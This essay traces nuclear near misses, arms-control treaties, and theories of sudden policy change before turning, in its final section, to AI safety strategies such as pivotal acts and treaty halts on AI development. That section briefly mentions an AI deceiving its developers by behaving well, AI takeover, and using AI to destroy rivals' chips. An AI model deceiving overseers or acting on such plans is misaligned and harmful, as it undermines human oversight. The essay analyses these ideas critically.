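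Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

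Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors had other information. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm would have led to a launch, because Soviet commanders would have waited for stronger evidence. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source, though it had an interest in saying so. The alarm came at a very tense time. Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and feared an American attack.

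Petrov's judgement could have been very valuable even if a launch was unlikely. Suppose that another officer had a one-in-two chance of reporting a real attack, and that Soviet leaders then had a 1-in-100 chance of launching. Petrov's decision would have cut the risk of war that night by half a percentage point, as much as a full year's risk if the annual risk were 1 in 200. If the war would have killed 200 million people, the expected saving would be a million lives. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

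### Locks, switches and a telegraph line

Most false alarms ended without a heroic intervention by one person. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape at the American air defence headquarters, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused similar warnings. Both times, commanders had a procedure for comparing one source with another.

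Accidents with the weapons were another danger. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed the switch.

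In the 1970s, Sandia's engineers designed a better system for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. They sealed the parts that set off a bomb behind "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a particular pattern of signals. They also added "weak links", components that fail early in a fire or crash, disabling the bomb before the strong links can fail. Other designers developed explosives that are much less likely to detonate in a fire or on impact. Robert Peurifoy, one of Sandia's managers, spent more than fifteen years trying to get the armed forces to fit these features to older weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser tells this story in *Command and Control* (2013).

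Engineers also made it harder to fire a weapon without permission. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry in charge. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. A rule prevented any member of a missile crew from launching alone. American submarines went without such locks for decades because the navy feared the codes might not reach them in a war.

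The superpowers improved their communications after the Cuban crisis, when diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive and Khrushchev had broadcast one of his offers on the radio to save time. They set up a teleprinter "hotline" in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain their fleets' movements. Later agreements set rules for warships that met at sea and required advance notice of missile tests.

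Engineers can estimate how much a weak link reduces the chance of an explosion in a fire, but nobody can say how many disasters such measures prevented. The American armed forces have acknowledged about thirty serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and none caused a nuclear explosion. That record is probably due largely to the engineers. But some of the worst risks ended when commanders changed how they operated. After a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

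### Are organisations too complicated to be safe?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that such protections can create new dangers. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied technologies in which many parts interact in unexpected ways and one failure spreads before anyone can stop it, and who believed that serious accidents in them are bound to happen eventually. A rival group of researchers had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents were rare, and attributed this to constant training, leaders who put safety first, and backups for every important part.

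Sagan tested the two views on American nuclear forces. Their discipline and funding should have favoured the optimists, but he found a long list of near accidents. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots were preparing to go when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his car's lights to stop them.

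The Thule crash was an even better example for Sagan. The bomber was monitoring a warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken cable. If its bombs had exploded near the base, they would have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, producing exactly the signals that commanders expected from an attack. The bomber made a false alarm from a broken cable less likely but introduced the risk of one from its own crash. This is a serious objection to defence in depth, which works only when the protections do not fail together or cause one another to fail.

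Sagan also doubted that organisations learn much from near accidents. Officers who report a mistake may damage their careers, secrecy keeps other bases from hearing about it, and commanders can present a lucky escape as proof that the system works.

The optimists' main answer is that, despite these mistakes, no accident ever caused a nuclear explosion and no false alarm led to war. Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), thought leaders were cautious, whatever their subordinates got wrong, because they feared a war could destroy their own country. John Mueller argues that the bomb was hardly needed to deter the major powers, since they had little wish to fight another world war anyway. Nina Tannenwald emphasises that antinuclear movements helped to create a moral taboo against using the bomb. American officials considered using nuclear weapons in Korea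 in the early 1950s, but by the Gulf War of 1991 few thought it a serious option.

These reasons explain why leaders chose not to start a nuclear war better than they explain why no accident started one. Fear of war may even make a false alarm more dangerous, because a leader who expects an attack has more reason to believe the warning. The optimists are right that one error was rarely enough to start a war, since several sceptical people still had to believe each alarm. But the protections were weaker in October 1962, when leaders needed them most, than in later decades.

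Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear near misses, thinks scholars have given too little weight to luck, by which he means good outcomes that nobody controlled. The Cuban missile crisis is strong evidence for his view. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb and invade the island, without knowing that Soviet forces there had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy did not know this either when he chose a blockade, though it makes his choice look even wiser now. He and Khrushchev also deserve less credit for ending the crisis because they helped cause it. The most likely explanation for eighty-one years without nuclear war is a combination of frightened leaders, sensible officers, better equipment and some luck, in proportions that nobody can estimate with confidence.

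### How governments undid the treaties

Few of the main limits on American and Russian weapons are still in force.

| Treaty | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to new states | Still in force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
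| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side | Expired in February 2026 |

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty allowed a long-range test from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and a short-range test from a mobile launcher. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence later explained that Russia had tested the same missile both ways, and so developed a weapon that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of its own breaches. President Trump, who also objected that China was free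 to build such missiles, withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019. Russia has since fired its new Oreshnik intermediate-range missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026 according to SIPRI.

In 2021 the two governments extended New START for five years, using a clause that allowed one extension. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump said experts should work on a new and better treaty instead (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

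The treaty's end did not immediately set off an arms race. Russia's foreign minister told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials want the next agreement to include China and cover Russia's short-range weapons, but China refuses to join until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

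The reductions under these treaties are easier to reverse than those under the Montreal Protocol, because the nuclear powers kept their laboratories and thousands of spare warheads. SIPRI estimates that the United States has 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia 2,604, and both could load some of them onto existing missiles. Limits on deployment are therefore easy to reverse. Destroying warheads has a more lasting effect, because rebuilding a large arsenal would take many years and a great deal of money. The INF missiles were also destroyed, although both countries are free to build new ones.

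SIPRI expects the world total of nuclear warheads to start rising again in the coming years, as Russia and the United States dismantle fewer old ones and other countries build new ones. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads too. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third conference in a row.

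On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces this pledge to Reagan and Gorbachev, who made it 41 years earlier, two years before signing the INF Treaty. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks.

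## When does slow work lead to sudden change?

Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty within three years of taking office, but by then Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting for three decades. In the other three cases, too, a short period of action followed long preparation. In the table, the decisive step is the act that changed the law or policy, and the last column shows how long the change would probably have been delayed without it.

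| Case | Work beforehand | Trigger | Decisive step | Later strengthening | Probable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Rising standards among FDA reviewers from the 1940s; Kefauver's hearings from 1959 | Front-page story about thalidomide, July 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | Rules on trials, 1963; review of older drugs | Several years, perhaps ten |
| Cars | Crash research from 1942; standards for government cars, 1965 | Exposure of General Motors' detectives, March 1966 | Vehicle Safety Act, September 1966 | Published crash tests from 1979; state belt laws from 1984 | A few years for an equally strong law |
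| Ozone layer | Research and boycott from 1974; Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Stricter limits in 1990 and 1992; fund for poorer countries | One to three years |
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists' meetings from the 1950s; protests; "zero option", 1981 | Gorbachev's arrival in office, March 1985 | Gorbachev's concessions and the INF Treaty, December 1987 | Larger cuts from 1991, but most treaties later lapsed | A decade or more for cuts on this scale |

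These delays are estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two. Preparation took from 13 years for the ozone layer to about 30 for nuclear weapons. After the trigger, Congress took three months to pass the drug law and six to pass the car law, while each treaty took more than two years. Slow work seems to have led to sudden change when people had a workable remedy ready and an event then weakened or replaced its opponents. Political scientists have explained this timing in several ways, but no explanation fits all four cases.

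### Muddling through

Charles Lindblom thought governments mostly change policy in small steps and are usually wise to do so. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to deal with inflation. In theory, the official should rank every goal at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market. Nobody has the time or knowledge for this. In practice, the official aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals, and chooses among a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. If the result is disappointing, the official tries another small change. One advantage of this approach, called incrementalism, is that small mistakes are easier to correct.

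Incrementalism is a good description of the work before and after the decisive steps. FDA reviewers came to expect more evidence over many years, and the first federal car standards copied much of an existing list. Incrementalism is less good at explaining the timing of the decisive steps. Kefauver's drug bill was close to failing in June 1962 but passed unanimously that autumn, although the arguments for it had hardly changed. Gorbachev gave up a whole class of missiles, which an official looking for small adjustments would not have proposed.

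*How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) quotes Lindblom's later remark that a fast series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. The ozone treaty comes close to this, since it tightened its limits in steps and took rich countries from no common limit on CFCs to a ban in nine years.

### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon used the idea of a *policy window* to explain why a proposal can get nowhere for years and then become law within months. A policy window is a short period in which a law or treaty that politicians had previously blocked can pass.

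Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that a window for policy change opens when, at the same time, politicians are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and they have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Attention can shift within days, but researchers, officials and lobbyists take years to revise a solution until it is technically sound, affordable and acceptable to the people who will vote on it, a process Kingdon called softening. Advocates therefore need to prepare solutions before politicians are interested, and they often attach them to a problem other than the one they started with. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

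The drug law fits this account closely. Kefauver had been working on a bill largely about prices, and an aide used thalidomide to revive it. Officials had chosen 17 safety devices for cars nine months before the scandal over the detectives. The zero option on missiles had been available since 1981, but agreement on it required a different Soviet leader.

The ozone treaty fits this pattern less well, because chemical substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987. Negotiators could still take a first step by building on the Vienna Convention and counting on companies to replace the remaining sprays. Apparently a remedy doesn't have to be complete when the chance to act comes, as long as people can start on it.

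The weakness of Kingdon's account is that it is hard to prove wrong, because any law that passes must have had some attention, a proposal and enough votes. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial studies that applied the account between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but say that few went into much depth or kept to the original concepts.

Policy windows that closed without reform are a better test of Kingdon's theory. The nuclear freeze campaign had enormous public attention and a simple proposal, but it lacked the votes in the Senate. When *Time* reported on thalidomide in February 1962, Kefauver's bill already existed, but few politicians had a motive to support it. In both cases one of Kingdon's conditions was missing, but we can usually find a missing condition once we know that a campaign failed.

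### Long stability and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policies stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Governments can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policies to small groups of specialists while problems accumulate. Eventually outsiders take notice, often because campaigners have changed how people see the issue or have taken it to a different court or committee. Politicians then act quickly on problems they had neglected for years.

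Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, liken sudden change after slow work to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of rock while pressure builds, and then they slip. The size of the earthquake depends on the accumulated pressure, not on any last push. If laws change the same way, whoever supplies the last push tends to get too much credit.

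Public budgets offer a way to test the idea on thousands of decisions. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to changing needs, the yearly changes across many programmes should roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If friction holds spending back and then gives way, there should be too many tiny changes, too many very large ones and too few in between. Researchers measure this with a statistic called L-kurtosis:

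$$\tau_4=\frac{\tfrac14\,E\bigl[(x_4-x_1)-3(x_3-x_2)\bigr]}{\tfrac12\,E\bigl[y_2-y_1\bigr]}$$

$x_1$ to $x_4$ are four changes drawn at random and sorted by size, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two changes drawn and sorted the same way, and $E$ is the average over many draws. The numerator is large when $x_1$ and $x_4$ are far apart and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are close together. A normal distribution has a value of about 0.123, and the maximum is 1.

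Baumgartner and colleagues examined 32 data series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, including elections, news coverage, laws and budgets. None followed a normal distribution, and budgets were the furthest from it.

| What changed | Number of changes | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in US presidential elections, by county | 1,778 | 0.25 |
| Share of US laws on each topic | 1,007 | 0.25 |
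| US budget, by category, 1947–2003 | 3,106 | 0.48 |
| Danish central government spending, 1971–2003 | 832 | 0.43 |
| Belgian budgets | 245 | 0.64 |

The Belgian score is the least reliable because the data cover only ten yearly changes. But *The shape of the budget* (Cavalieri, 2025), a study of European budgets from 1995 to 2022, found the same pattern in every country it covered. The Eurozone debt crisis led to large cuts, while the Covid pandemic appeared to have a negligible effect.

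Pooling yearly changes ignores their order, so ten consecutive rises of 5 per cent look like ten unrelated small changes, although together they increase a budget by 63 per cent. Segal and Baumgartner therefore looked for runs of changes in the same direction among 3,699 yearly changes in 60 categories of the American budget from 1947 to 2014. About 65 per cent of the changes belonged to runs of at least four years. Changes within these runs were about as uneven as the rest, with an L-kurtosis of 0.58 compared with 0.57. They should have been more even if slow accumulation were an alternative to bursts.

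Six of the 202 growing runs that lasted four years or more produced half of the total percentage growth. One was Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, which roughly quadrupled between 1966 and 1967 and then grew fairly steadily until 2014. Another was housing assistance, which jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in the mid-1970s. Much of that jump was probably bookkeeping, because Congress had just created a rent subsidy and the budget recorded many years of payments at once.

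The researchers have also had to qualify some of their claims. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, described budget changes with a power law, a formula in which changes become rarer only slowly as they get larger. *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) cautions against the graphs commonly used to identify power laws. Two of these three researchers had worked on the earlier study. The excess of very large budget changes is real whether or not it follows a power law.

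Besides friction, the excess could also come from pooling different kinds of budgets. Pension budgets are steady and disaster relief budgets are volatile, so a study that pools them will find more tiny changes and more huge ones than a single bell curve would produce, even if the changes in each budget follow a bell curve. The budget studies are therefore good evidence that policy changes unevenly, but weaker evidence about the cause.

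The four cases partly fit Baumgartner and Jones's account. After the burst of car standards in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the American agency issued no major new ones for twelve years, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. The ozone treaty fits less well, because governments kept tightening it every few years. The period before a burst can also be busier than it looks, and Segal and Baumgartner give the example of the FDA between the drug laws of 1938 and 1962.

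A burst of new rules doesn't always improve safety quickly. Over the long run, deaths per mile on American roads fell no faster after 1966 than before, partly because millions of people replaced their cars one at a time and changed their habits slowly. CFC production fell much more suddenly because few companies made the chemicals. Control of nuclear warheads was also concentrated, with two governments holding nearly all of them. A sudden decision is most likely to make people safer quickly when few companies or governments control the hazard.

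### Do reforms need disasters?

None of the four triggers in the table was a disaster that killed large numbers of people in the country that acted. Thalidomide did most of its damage abroad, the ozone hole was discovered through measurements, and General Motors' detectives hurt nobody. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) adds the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed no one and had little to do with genetic modification. In the following years, opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries, and several banned it. Mad cow disease may have contributed more to this opposition, although it also had little to do with genetic modification.

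Disasters do not reliably lead to reform either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had graded their own disaster policies from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 did not improve more than others in the next four years, and the relationship between disasters and improvement was slightly negative. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 and Japan's hardly changed.

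Self-assessment is a poor measure of reform, because a government that has just suffered a catastrophe may judge itself more harshly, and an average over 22 activities can hide one important new law. Even so, the result is a useful correction to most earlier research, which relied on single-country histories that tend to start from famous disasters.

Preparation may explain part of the difference. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the University at Albany's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, an earthquake creates much more pressure for reform than a hurricane that does equal damage, because scientists have done more work on earthquakes beforehand. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland names only one hurricane,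 Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as the other disasters shown. This is some of the best evidence for Kingdon's claim that ready solutions matter, because it compares disasters that do similar damage but differ in preparation. But earthquakes also come without warning, so governments have to rely on stronger buildings, whereas they can evacuate people before a hurricane.

People also need to agree on what caused the harm. The Covid pandemic killed millions, and some scientists suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Because the origin is uncertain, opponents of stricter rules can deny that the pandemic is relevant. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 killed nobody directly, but everyone knew which ship had leaked, and the next year Congress passed a law phasing in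 double hulls for tankers.

### City fires and factory accidents

Governments learned slowly from city fires, even though there were many of them. Boston burned in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872, according to a list compiled by The Roots of Progress. Governments learned more specific lessons from later fires in single buildings. About 600 people died in Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903, and 146 workers died at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York in 1911. Building codes then put more emphasis on exits, unlocked doors that open outwards, and fire-resistant interior materials.

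Some protection came from businesses rather than laws. Early electrical wiring was often so bad that it caused more fires, so fire insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test products, and its label became a valued sign of quality. No single act stands out in this history, partly because each city wrote its own code, and a sudden reform in one city made little difference nationally. The gradual national improvement may therefore be the sum of many sudden local improvements.

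Factory safety also improved gradually, but the law on who paid for accidents changed almost everywhere in America within ten years. In 1900 an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer had been negligent. The employer could win by showing that another worker had caused the accident, or that the victim had known the job was dangerous. Under the new workers' compensation laws, employers paid a fixed amount for most injuries, whoever was at fault. By the end of 1920, 42 of the 48 states had such a law.

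Workers' compensation already had foreign models, since Germany had adopted a similar system in 1884 and Britain in 1897. Reformers had also documented the harm, including Crystal Eastman, who counted 526 people killed at work in one year in the county around Pittsburgh. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor argue in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000) that many employers came to support workers' compensation because courts and legislatures were making lawsuits more expensive and less predictable. No disaster explains the timing. New York had passed its first compensation law in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down the day before the Triangle fire.

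Compensation gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents, with mixed results. The economist James Chelius found that it reduced deaths from machinery, but Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners worked with little supervision, and paying for injuries was often cheaper for mine owners than preventing them. According to the National Safety Council, accidental deaths at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to about 18 in 1970, the year Congress created a federal agency for workplace safety.

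Compensation laws show that a sudden change can come from dispersed effort. Forty-two legislatures passed them within a decade, and the others would almost certainly have gone ahead without any one governor or campaigner.

### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol caused an early disaster and experts warned against it, but effective limits took half a century. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who later led the team that chose CFCs, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent delirium. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following spring.

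The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public slowly, without anyone noticing. A government committee then examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good reason for a ban but recommended that the government keep studying the question. The government did not, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry.

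This window closed partly because the disaster had exposed a different danger from the one Henderson feared. Better ventilation and handling could protect the refinery workers, and once the poisonings stopped, the problem seemed solved. The harm to children was spread across the country and took years to develop. No doctor could trace a particular child's learning difficulties to exhaust fumes.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. But the first large cut in lead came from an effort to reduce smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 prompted manufacturers to fit catalytic converters. Leaded petrol ruins these, so petrol stations had to start selling unleaded fuel in 1974. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. That result helped persuade the EPA in 1985 to cut the permitted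 lead in petrol by about 90 per cent. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

Kingdon's account explains much of this, since a solution to one problem opened the way to solving another. The case is less encouraging for people who prepare and wait, because Henderson was right in 1925 but died in 1944, three decades before the change. If the 1925 committee had recommended a ban and the government had followed its advice, the ban would probably have been one of the most valuable decisive interventions in the history of public health.

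### Technologies that people held back

People sometimes restrain a technology without a disaster or any single decisive act. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews three case studies by AI Impacts. One is about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount. No country has tried it on a large scale, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments. For years researchers hardly published on the subject, a norm that many people maintained but one respected person could weaken. After the chemist Paul Crutzen published an influential paper on it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

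The other two cases involve regulators and ethics committees. Researchers rarely infect volunteers deliberately to test vaccines, and did not do so for Covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa suggests that such caution lasts because officials take the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well.

Restraint does not always make people safer. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight has made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries' limits on nuclear power may cause thousands of deaths a year, largely because coal is more dangerous. The temptation in these cases may also have been weaker than it appears. Cooling the planet would benefit almost everyone, but no company could collect most of the financial gain. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show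 real restraint.

### How the choice of cases distorts the pattern

Because the four main cases are mostly successes, they probably make preparation look more effective than it is. Suppose 160 campaigns prepare carefully and 40 do not, and one in twenty succeeds in each group. A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that eight had prepared, and may conclude that preparation caused their success, although it made no difference. Leaded petrol and the nuclear freeze help correct this error, but they are also famous, and most failed campaigns left little behind except leaflets and draft bills.

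Decisive acts are also more likely to become famous. The signing of a treaty is dated and photographed, but nobody commemorates an insurer's test of a better plug. Any list of well-known cases will therefore tend to overrepresent decisive interventions relative to dispersed effort.

Hindsight makes events look more orderly than they were, because people who know the outcome easily mistake whatever happened around the same time for a cause. For example, AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, although governments adopted the convention two months before the British team published its findings.

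Hindsight can also make a decisive step look less important by making the outcome seem inevitable. The estimate that a CFC treaty would have come within three years depends heavily on the scientific proof that arrived in March 1988. In 1987 nobody could be sure what the evidence would show or when it would come. The delays in the table may therefore be too short, especially for the ozone layer.

Survivorship bias has the opposite effect to fame, because it favours patient trial and error. Boston could burn four times and still improve its buildings, so its history includes both the fires and the lessons learned from them. Such histories make learning from accidents look more reliable than it would be for a hazard such as nuclear war, whose first disaster might leave few people to record it.

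## Which AI safety strategies rely on decisive acts?

Some researchers think that advanced AI is a hazard of this kind, and that its first serious failure could kill everyone. They therefore look for one large act that would remove the danger, such as a treaty that stops the most advanced AI research everywhere. Others expect failures that people can survive and learn from, and would rather add many partial protections. Both sides appeal to history, but they disagree mainly about how suddenly AI's abilities will grow, whether people would survive its first serious failure, and whether several protections would fail at once.

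### The case for a pivotal act

A *pivotal act* is a single large act, usually carried out with advanced AI, that moves the world off a dangerous path. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument for one in 2022. Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. Yudkowsky thinks they can't do this with an AI capable of killing everyone, because the first failure would leave nobody to correct it. Experience with weaker systems helps only so far, because some problems, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, may appear only once the system is powerful.

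Building one safe system would not be enough, because the chips and knowledge needed to build an unsafe one keep spreading. Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. The first group would therefore have to use its AI to stop the rest. Yudkowsky's usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power the task requires, and said he was not recommending it.

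Yudkowsky argued that a weaker and safer AI could not carry out a pivotal act, because any AI able to stop every other project would also be dangerous if it went wrong. He would accept an AI that could carry out such an act if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain extinction and nobody can persuade or compel the other developers to stop by ordinary means.

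### Stopping AI development by treaty

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if all careful developers held back, they would only postpone the danger unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. He now campaigns for such a stop. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. Soares writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that a weaker claim has become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

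*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book, explains why governments might be able to enforce a halt. Only a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Copying this supply chain would probably take a country more than a decade. In August 2025 developers needed more than 100,000 chips to train a leading model, and each chip used about as much electricity as an American home. Satellites can spot data centres of that size. Putting one inside a mountain would not hide its power lines, and running 200,000 chips on diesel generators instead would take about 20 tanker lorries of fuel a day.

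Inspectors can't find ideas as easily as buildings. The supplement proposes making it illegal to publish certain AI research, and estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve the leading methods. Some would continue illegally, but they would work more slowly without funding or respectable colleagues. The campaigners for a halt accept this partial measure because it would reduce the danger, the same reasoning their opponents apply to AI safety in general.

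The plan depends on acting soon because, as methods improve, developers will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have more trouble finding those chips. AI that could do AI research would make enforcement harder still, since people could copy it and run it on much less hardware than they needed to train it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not yet exist. According to MIRI's *Summary*, governments that signed would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. They could impose sanctions to stop others from building it and, as a last resort, use limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities.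 The treaty would still rely on force, but governments would use it openly, under agreed rules, and without needing an advanced AI.

The campaigners' main historical precedents are arms treaties. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to the book, cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as models for checking compliance. The inspections under the INF Treaty support this comparison. There is less historical support for the idea that rivals will give up a technology before either has a secure lead in it, and the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

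Abecassis offers a more hopeful comparison, with former enemies who allied against an urgent common threat. It applies only if governments come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. The supplement on shutting down AI development also mentions the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which biologists voluntarily gave up some genetic experiments. According to the supplement, AI researchers would be unlikely to do the same without a law, because they have so much money at stake.

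Yudkowsky told *The New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* takes this to mean that he considers testing models and studying how they work meaningless. That interpretation goes further than his remark, which was about what would make his book a success.

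In November 2026, others called for faster measures than a treaty. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody slows development. Preventing a catastrophe may then require a pause, or something close to one, within 6 to 12 months, and Jurkovic thinks most non-technical AI safety work will not pay off that soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within a similar period.

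Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a single company could start a pause. It would stop work on more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if no other company followed. Such a pause might be decisive, but unlike a pivotal act it would be easy to reverse.

### Many actors and one large change

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that the world needs to change course but does not want a single AI developer to force the change. His essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that meant to hack its rivals' computers or destroy their chips would have to hire people willing to do so. Other organisations would stop trusting the company, and its staff would find it hard to trust one another. As people changed jobs, rivals would hear of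 the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to finish first. If the company did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

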